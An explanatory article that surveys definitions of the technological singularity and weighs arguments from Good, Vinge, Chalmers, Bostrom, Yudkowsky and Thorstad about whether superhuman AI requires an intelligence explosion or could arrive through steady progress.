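# The technological singularity and whether superhuman AI requires a sharp transition

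## What a singularity is and what counts as superhuman

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. In the best-known version, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build still better ones, and machine ability rapidly outgrows human ability. Many accounts of superhuman AI assume this kind of rapid acceleration. The open question is whether AI must go through it to become better than people, or could get there at an ordinary pace, as other technologies have improved.

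Whether superhuman AI requires a sharp transition depends on what "singularity" and "better than people" mean, and writers use both phrases loosely. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine definitions of "singularity". One is an inflexion point, when technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what some other writers mean by the word. Most of the literature falls into three groups: an explosion of machine intelligence, a limit on prediction, and accelerating technological change. Mathematicians have a fourth meaning, older and much stricter, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing it with the other three.

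### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the mathematicians

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", meaning a very rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI. He gave no figure for the speed, and the definition doesn't require anything to become infinite.

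Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the word for the point at which "our models must be discarded" because the world no longer works as they assume. This definition emphasizes what people can know. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. He wrote that superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their computers, or from biologists improving the human brain.

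The word goes back further. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a 1950s conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge reads von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he borrowed the term from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and from physics, where it is a place where the rules change. Vinge expected events to move very fast, but his claim about the limit on prediction is separate and could hold even if superhuman minds arrived slowly.

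The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil starts from the history of technology and holds that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. By his estimate, the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first will amount to about twenty thousand. He expects growth to stay finite, with "no discontinuity, no rupture", although people who have not enhanced their minds will experience the steep part of the curve as a break. One weakness of this definition is that a plain exponential has no distinct steep part. It doubles in the same time everywhere, and where it seems to turn upward depends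 on the scale of the axes.

The standard mathematical example is y = 1/x. As x shrinks toward zero, y passes every finite value, and at zero the function has no value. If the horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is AI ability, a curve that passes every finite level before some date t\* has a vertical asymptote at t\*, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "singularity" only for this kind of asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone working on such models believes a real quantity will go to infinity. The usual view is that the model will fail before t\*, much as an exponential describes the early growth of an animal population but stops fitting as the habitat fills. Such a model can still be a good guide to the years before it fails. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" as the ninth meaning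 of "singularity", remarks that few if any people find it plausible, and regrets that the word has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Specialists disagree on the labels. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. As Good used it, the phrase covers far more, including a burst of progress that multiplies AI ability a thousandfold and then levels off.

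Some of the meanings also conflict in their strong forms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the field into three schools that match Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and observed that their strong claims contradict one another, although their modest claims are mutually supportive. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Vinge's strong claim implies that nobody can make this forecast, because it would require guessing what a greater mind would do. Good's strong claim implies that the trend line is far too slow, because machines would by then be doing the research at machine speed.

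### Four kinds of sharp transition

People who say that AI will undergo a "sharp transition" may mean any of four things. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. A fast rise is growth at a high rate. Accelerating growth is growth at a rising rate. A mathematical singularity is the vertical asymptote just described. The series below show an imaginary score for AI ability at the start of each year, beginning at 100. The top row is a baseline that grows by a steady 10 percent a year.

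| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Jump | 100 | 110 | 121 | 314 | 345 | 380 |
| Fast rise | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Accelerating growth | 100 | 110 | 122 | 137 | 155 | 176 |
| Mathematical singularity | 100 | 111 | 125 | 143 | 167 | 200 |

In the row with the jump, ability rises by ten years' worth of ordinary progress between year 2 and year 3, then goes back to growing by 10 percent a year. In the row with the fast rise, ability doubles every year and ends far higher than in any other row, but there is no jump or acceleration because the growth rate stays at 100 percent.

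Accelerating growth can be modest. Here the rate rises by one percentage point a year, from 10 percent to 14, and after five years the score is only 15 points above the steady row. However long this pattern continues, the score on any date is finite. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when the growth rate keeps rising without an increase in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

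The bottom row follows the formula 1,000/(10 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. Its early values are hard to distinguish from those in the accelerating row. At year 9 it is only 1,000, while the doubling series is 51,200. It overtakes the doubling series only in the last four days before year 10, and it passes every finite level before year 10. A singularity of this kind always involves accelerating growth and a very fast rise near the end, but it does not require a jump. The other three patterns can all occur without a singularity.

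In everyday speech, "acceleration" often means that each year adds more than the year before, which is true of any exponential. Economists look instead at the percentage growth rate, which is constant in the doubling series. By that standard, Kurzweil's simple exponentials are not accelerating, but the "double" exponentials he also reports are, because their growth rate itself grows. Jumps can also be hard to identify in real data. Companies release AI models one at a time, so every record of AI ability rises in steps, and what looks like a jump in yearly data may be a steep climb in monthly data. Stating the size of a step in years of earlier progress partly solves this problem.

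### Levels of superhuman ability

A system is superhuman in a domain when it outperforms the best human experts at one kind of task. Chess computers reached that level around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and no runaway improvement came before or after. Superhuman AI in a single domain therefore doesn't require a sharp transition.

Whether superhuman AI requires a sharp transition remains an open question for broadly superhuman systems, meaning those better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. An AI would qualify if it were even slightly better than the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at drafting contracts, and so on through nearly every profession.

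Superintelligence, the term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, also requires a wide margin over humans. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and explicitly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, however much they achieve, because they are not single intellects and they do many things worse than one person, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, kept the idea in different words, describing an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is slightly stricter, since the machine must far surpass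 people at *all* intellectual activities.

These definitions don't specify what the advantage consists of. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. The distinction affects when we date the transition, because a fast, tireless copy of a good engineer could be superhuman at any job with a deadline long before it had an idea that no engineer could have had.

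### Terms for inputs, speed and ability

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it, or test research ideas. All three uses need the same chips, so a laboratory that uses more of them for one large training run has fewer left for experiments or for running the AI systems that help its researchers.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It rises when researchers find better methods, even if the hardware stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Gains in efficiency and compute multiply, so doubling both the efficiency and the number of chips has the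 same effect as using four times as many chips with the old methods.

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity of research progress with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 1 percent more researchers yields about 0.5 percent more progress, and twice as many researchers yields about 41 percent more. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of researchers would double progress. Most arguments over whether AI progress will be self-reinforcing are about the size of a few elasticities.

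Take-off is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the fourth chapter of Bostrom's book, lists three speeds: slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, moderate take-off months or years, and fast take-off minutes to days. Vinge had earlier distinguished a "soft" take-off, which lasts years, from a "hard" one, which might be over in less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. A soft take-off in Vinge's terms is a moderate one in Bostrom's. Both classify take-offs only by how long they last, so a six-month take-off could consist of one large jump, rapid but constant growth, or growth that speeds up throughout.

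Researchers need a measure of ability to plot any of this on a graph, and two are in common use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. Because the horizon measures human time, a model with a four-hour horizon may take only ten minutes on a task that would take a person four hours. It also fails about half the tasks of that length.

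The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. A single benchmark can no longer distinguish the leading models once they score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the easy ones to the hard ones. Unlike hours, the index's points are not a natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues use the index for their calculations but warn that both it and the time horizon have flaws.

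The choice of scale affects whether progress seems to speed up. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every year while their index score rises by ten points a year, the same progress appears as an exponential on one graph and a straight line on the other. A mathematical singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm.

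## The arguments that smarter-than-human AI would set off an explosion

If an intelligence explosion starts before AI outperforms people, AI becomes superhuman through a sharp transition. An explosion that starts only afterwards would be a consequence of superhuman AI, which could have arrived at any pace. Good, the philosopher David Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all gave arguments for an explosion, but in their arguments it starts at different levels of AI ability.

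### Explosions that start from superhuman AI

Good's argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

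Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he explicitly puts the machine first, writing that it "will lead to" the explosion.

The step from 3 to 4 has a gap, because a machine that designs better machines than people do might still not be able to improve on itself. Chalmers (2010) closes this gap in *The Singularity*. The best machine the ultraintelligent machine can design is better than the best machine people can design. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design something better than itself, and by similar reasoning so can its successor. The argument doesn't establish how much better each machine is, and ever-smaller improvements can go on forever without passing a fixed ceiling.

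A teacher in a Berkeley audience pointed out to Chalmers that Good's reasoning seems to work equally well for teaching. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers, in a reply to critics also titled *The Singularity*, treats this as a useful test of the argument. It isn't clear that anyone can train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better, and the limits of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. AI design may differ from teaching in all these respects, but Good's four steps don't show that it does.

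Chalmers's own version uses three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

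"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. War or a shortage of resources could stop them, or people or the AI systems themselves could decide not to create more. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that developers can easily improve to make more intelligent AI. Those developers can be human, so the premise doesn't require AI to improve AI. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation, which copies the workings of a brain in software, may not qualify, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter one. If emulation came first, Chalmers would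 expect it to help researchers find an extendible method.

Chalmers supports the third premise, that AI+ will lead to AI++, by mathematical induction, a form of proof that goes from each step to the next. The first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator by some factor. If every system can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least that factor, a long enough chain of systems reaches AI++. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

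Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence. Reaching AI++ then takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection to an explosion in intelligence itself. In his reply to the 26 commentaries on his article, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

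The induction does not establish how fast the explosion would happen. At two years per generation, 49 generations would take 98 years, and growth would be exponential at a constant rate. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also quotes a "speed explosion" that Yudkowsky described in 1996. In this scenario, computing speed doubles after every two years of research, measured in the researchers' subjective time. Once AI systems of human ability do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which makes this a mathematical singularity. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process before then, and Yudkowsky does not endorse this argument from hardware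 trends in his later work.

### Explosions that can start at or below human level

Bostrom's 2014 argument concerns two quantities. Optimization power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes.

1. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Optimization power will increase during take-off, first because people put more work into a promising system and then because the system works on itself.
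3. At a point called the crossover, the system begins to supply most of the effort, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.
4. Recalcitrance will probably be low around human level.
5. So take-off will probably be fast or moderate, although, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, Bostrom does not rule out a slow one.

In symbols, dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Well past the crossover, O is roughly proportional to I. If R then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If R falls as 1/I, the equation has a mathematical singularity.

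Bostrom's worked example assumes that recalcitrance falls. At first only outsiders work on the system, with constant effort c, so its intelligence I grows as dI/dt = cI and doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the system supplies as much effort as the outsiders, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) repeats the rest of Bostrom's timetable, in which intelligence has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the crossover and becomes infinite at 18 months.

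In this account, the take-off begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult, and the crossover comes later. A system could therefore take over its own development while the best human experts were still better than it at most things, or long after it had passed them. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* complained that Bostrom gives no quantitative sense of where the crossover lies.

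Yudkowsky's "seed AI" starts from a lower level:

1. People will build a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design although it may be worse than people at most other things.
2. Each improved version will be better at making further improvements.
3. Beyond some threshold, the improvements will continue without outside help.
4. So the program will pass human ability on its way to superintelligence.

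Yudkowsky calls the threshold criticality, after the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction that a system past this threshold would reach superintelligence on "a timescale of weeks or less". Below the threshold, much of the system's improvement would come from programmers and trial and error.

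Chalmers writes that the chain of designers need not begin at human level, provided that a less intelligent system can produce one more intelligent than itself. But he considers people the clearest example of designers who can do so. His theoretical example of a less intelligent designer is the Gödel machine, a self-improving program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote.

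### Which comes first

The table compares where each explosion starts with the level that defines broadly superhuman AI.

| Argument | Ability when the explosion starts | Does it start before AI is broadly superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Far above the best people | No |
| Chalmers | Just above the best people | No |
| Yudkowsky's speed explosion | Equal to people | Yes |
| Bostrom's crossover | Above an ordinary adult | Possibly |
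| Yudkowsky's seed AI | Below people at most tasks | Yes |

Good's and Chalmers's arguments cannot support the claim that superhuman AI requires an explosion, because the explosions they describe require superhuman AI. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his second premise needs only a small, finite extension to get from AI to AI+. On his account, AI can therefore pass the best human minds through routine improvement over as much as several decades. Someone who rejects only his third premise can still expect superhuman AI without an explosion.

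In the seed-AI argument, the speed explosion and an early crossover, the explosion comes before superhuman AI. These arguments show that an explosion could carry AI past people, but not that it is the only way AI could pass them. To show that a sharp transition must come first, they would also have to assume either that ordinary research would stall below the superhuman level or that a feedback loop would always take over before research reached that level.

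There is a reasonable case that a feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve itself, would begin before AI is broadly superhuman. A broadly superhuman system is better than people at AI research, so at some earlier point AI must have become about as good at it as they are. The loop would come first if AI still lagged in law, medicine or physics at that point. But AI research might be one of the last skills that AI masters, in which case most superhuman abilities would come before the loop. The loop might also be weak, adding a little to the pace of research each year without causing an explosion.

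*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, argues against an early explosion on the grounds that only human-level minds can work on machines until the machines match people, and that research by such minds doesn't turn a clearly subhuman system into a clearly superhuman one within days. This objection is strong against a very fast take-off that depends on human programmers, but weaker against a seed AI, which could be excellent at AI research and poor at everything else, or could run as thousands of fast copies. A commenter on the essay added that AI in narrow fields has often gone from below human level to above it quickly, so the historical comparison depends heavily on which examples are chosen.

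### Thorstad's attack on the growth assumptions

All these arguments assume that gains in ability will lead to further large gains. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges this assumption. Earlier critics had mostly argued that general intelligence is a confused idea or that machines will not reach human level soon. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense and that AI may approach human level, but disputes the more specific claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude (each a factor of ten) more intelligent than people.

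Sustaining such growth is much harder than starting it. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with a curve that became infinite in 2026. Growth then slowed, and the population in 2026 is about eight billion. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect AI growth to slow too, and argues that supporters of the explosion have not overcome them. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), a working paper, called the growth assumptions "implausible", but the published version softened this to "undersupported".

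Thorstad first argues that sustained accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough. Replying to *Summary* (Harris 2024), a short account of the paper on an online forum, RobertM asked what evidence could ever satisfy Thorstad before the explosion itself took place. The complaint is fair, since Thorstad doesn't specify a test. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and a low starting probability is reasonable for growth that has few precedents.

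The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers, human or machine, make the easiest discoveries first, so each later one takes more work. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied that economic models can assume steeply diminishing returns and still produce a mathematical singularity. In these models, AI does most useful work and its output pays for more AI workers, so the research workforce can grow faster than discoveries become harder. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He counts them as one of five reasons for doubt, and says supporters need a strong argument to outweigh them. The two positions are compatible, because diminishing returns can prevent an explosion but whether they do depends on how steep they are.

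Thorstad's third concern is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can do nothing about the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, could hold back everything else. Luuk similarly argues that greater intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but doesn't shorten the test, though Luuk accepts that experiments in purely digital fields can be much faster.

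Another reader of Harris's summary, calebp, replied that the inputs to AI research can partly replace one another. A laboratory that is short of data can develop algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. RobertM observed that bottlenecks did not keep AI below human level in chess or Go. These replies show that bottlenecks need not stop progress, but they don't show that researchers can always get around them. Even by Thorstad's own arithmetic, research could speed up tenfold, which would fit ten years of work into one.

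The fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits, including the supply of energy and the size of atoms. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but sees no reason to think the human brain is near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum. His reply leaves room for machines well beyond human level, but it doesn't establish how fast they would get there.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may grow far more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains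 in performance.

Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. On the Elo scale used for chess, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his induction works on some scales of intelligence but not on others, such as a logarithmic one. An explosion depends on the ability to design the next system, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

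### The support for Chalmers's and Bostrom's premises

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from someone who would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He argues that Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

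Both criticisms weaken the example, but Chalmers has a good answer to the one about confusion, because he had restated the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only an ability, such as programming, that people can build into machines at a higher level than their own and that improves in proportion as it is used to build successors. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, must then rise with it. The objection that one early observation proves little about later generations still stands.

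Bostrom gives more detailed scenarios, which Thorstad sorts into three groups. Some are plausible but don't lead to an explosion. For example, a new AI system might run on more computers or read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has the library's contents and is not superintelligent. Other scenarios mostly restate the conclusion. Bostrom imagines that one missing insight might take AI from below human level to far above it, or that a system's general reasoning might suddenly overtake its specialised skills. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls such scenarios circular because they assume the rapid progress they are supposed to explain.

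Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* doubted that spare hardware and unread text would still be available when AI reached human level, because developers would already have used both. One participant answered that a weaker system might be unable to use these resources, but admitted that this only changes where the sudden change happens. The development of language models has since supported the doubt about text, because developers trained them on much of the internet well before the models could match human experts.

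Thorstad's third group consists of Bostrom's reading of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to intelligence. But the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that a correct reading of this history would not support even exponential growth in intelligence.

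The rise in research effort doesn't by itself establish this, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed per unit of capacity, not per doubling. With transistor counts doubling every two years, chips in 2014 were gaining transistors about three million times as fast as in 1971, for eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance fell by a factor of about 165,000. If design effort rose in proportion to the number of transistors, the equation would still give a mathematical singularity. But a chip with a thousand times as many transistors doesn't do a thousand times as much good research. Thorstad's doubts about turning hardware into intelligence are therefore a stronger objection to Bostrom's example than the rise in research effort.

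### Explosions that stop

An explosion could matter even if it had limits. In Chalmers's own illustration, his induction needs to hold for only one type of AI and for fewer than 100 generations. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another reader of Harris's summary, would use "singularity" for something milder still, an economy that grows more than tenfold within a decade. That would take growth of about 26 percent a year and would not require machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

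Chalmers also argues that faster thinking and more thinkers could have much the same effect as higher intelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Such a being would be far more capable than us even if a gifted scientist could have had each of its thoughts. The example is extreme, because it speeds up the work more than 150 million times, but a thousandfold speed-up would also transform any research that didn't have to wait for slow experiments.

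Thorstad's critique targets growth that continues over several orders of magnitude, so it only partly applies to these weaker explosions and to AI that surpasses people by a small margin. Thorstad writes that declining research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building AI slightly better than the best experts in nearly every field might require no more than that.

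## How AI could pass human ability at a steady pace

Superhuman AI and a singularity are logically independent, and simple arithmetic is enough to show that either could occur without the other. Many accounts, however, include superhuman AI in the definition of a singularity. A University of Sydney article, written after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, defines a singularity by two features. The system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

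### A steady doubling

Suppose an AI system's ability, measured by its output, starts at one eighth of the best expert's in some field and doubles every year. It equals the expert's after three years and is eight times as great after six. The growth rate stays at 100 percent a year, so the system passes the expert without a jump in ability or a rise in the growth rate, and there is no mathematical singularity.

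People might still find the doubling abrupt, since the system goes from half as good as the expert to twice as good in two years. But the rise can be slower. At 10 percent a year, the system would need about 22 years to match the expert and another 22 to become eight times as good. The growth rate can even fall from year to year. If developers add one eighth of the human standard every year, growth drops from 100 percent in the first year to 14 percent in the seventh, when the system matches the expert. AI fails to pass the standard only if progress stops too early, or if the gains shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds the gap.

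The example assumes that "twice as good" has a clear meaning. It does for a measure such as pages translated per hour, but perhaps not for intelligence as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if minds can be ranked on a single scale, and they doubt that such a scale exists. Ranking alone would not be enough, because doubling also requires meaningful ratios between scores. The example therefore shows only that a quantity can pass a given level without speeding up, and is not a forecast.

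People associate superhuman AI with a sharp transition partly for historical reasons. According to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, an essay by a researcher who entered the field in 2013 or 2014, the arguments about AI redesigning itself were a response to people who thought that human-level AI was impossible, or that AI could not exceed human ability by much. Anyone who already accepts that ordinary research can take AI well past human ability doesn't need those arguments.

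### Larger models and better methods

The most direct route is for developers to keep training larger models on more chips while human researchers find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index across many orders of magnitude. If compute keeps multiplying at a constant rate, the index therefore rises in a straight line, whether or not AI does any of the research.

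Steady progress takes ever more research, because discoveries become harder to find. AI companies have kept up by buying more chips and growing their staff two- to threefold a year. If they ran short of money or chips, progress would slow, and AI could take much longer to surpass human ability or stall first.

Another worry is that models trained on human writing will level off near human ability, because they have nobody better to imitate. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned without any human games, by playing itself millions of times over a few days, and then beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the world's best players.

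AlphaGo Zero improved itself in one sense, but people wrote its learning method, and playing Go did not teach it to write a better one. Its skill at Go rose very fast without setting off an intelligence explosion. The method is harder to use in fields such as law or management because every game of Go has a clear winner, while people in those fields may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

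### Faster systems and more copies

AI could also outperform people without thinking better than they do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and becomes more capable with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people do things that other animals cannot.

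AI could pass human ability without being a better kind of mind, either by running in more copies or by working faster. Suppose an AI system matches a good engineer and costs as much to run as the engineer's salary. If the running cost halves every year, the number of copies the same budget pays for doubles every year, reaching eight after three years. A single system that worked 50 times as fast as the engineer would finish a year's work in about a week.

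Speed is more useful than extra copies. In the guide's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. Copies help most when they can divide the work, but they lose time communicating with one another. According to Bostrom, electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, but an AI system gains much less than that if it needs many more steps than a brain does to reach the same answer.

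A participant in the guide's online discussion doubted that extra minds would help science much. Using four lists of significant advances, they found that the number of advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. They blamed the decline on poor organisation. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and said that each new experiment had to be far more complicated than the last.

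On either explanation, a million copies of a good scientist would do much less than a million times as much science. That seriously limits this route for great discoveries, but it matters less for reviewing contracts or testing software, where each copy can take a separate job.

Whether a fleet of copies counts as superintelligent depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded groups. Leo and Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Collective superintelligence*, based on the 2014 book, includes groups that vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

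### Many specialised systems

Broad ability could be spread across many systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together cover nearly every intellectual task. One service might translate and another design aircraft, while others would coordinate these or develop new services on request. In this model, general intelligence is the whole collection's capacity to produce new abilities.

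Drexler separates competence from learning. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Similarly, a released AI system can perform extremely well without ever modifying itself, while a separate development process gathers data from many copies and produces the next version. A superhuman translation service would need deep knowledge of the world but would not need to know how to redesign itself.

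A collection of AI services could become broadly superhuman one service at a time. If the services surpassed experts at another 5 percent of intellectual tasks each year, they would surpass experts at 95 percent of tasks after 19 years, without a sharp jump in any year.

Drexler reasons that AI can gradually automate human tasks and that, because AI research consists of such tasks, AI can gradually automate all of it. He considers this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. His proposal does not involve a single machine that transforms itself, but it does not guarantee a steady pace and is compatible with very fast progress. It also differs from what developers went on to build, which was mostly general-purpose language models that each handle a wide range of tasks.

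### Altman's "gentle singularity"

The best-known statement of the gradual view is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the take-off had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". In his account, people are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it, and soon expect it. Progress looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, but Altman describes it as "one smooth curve".

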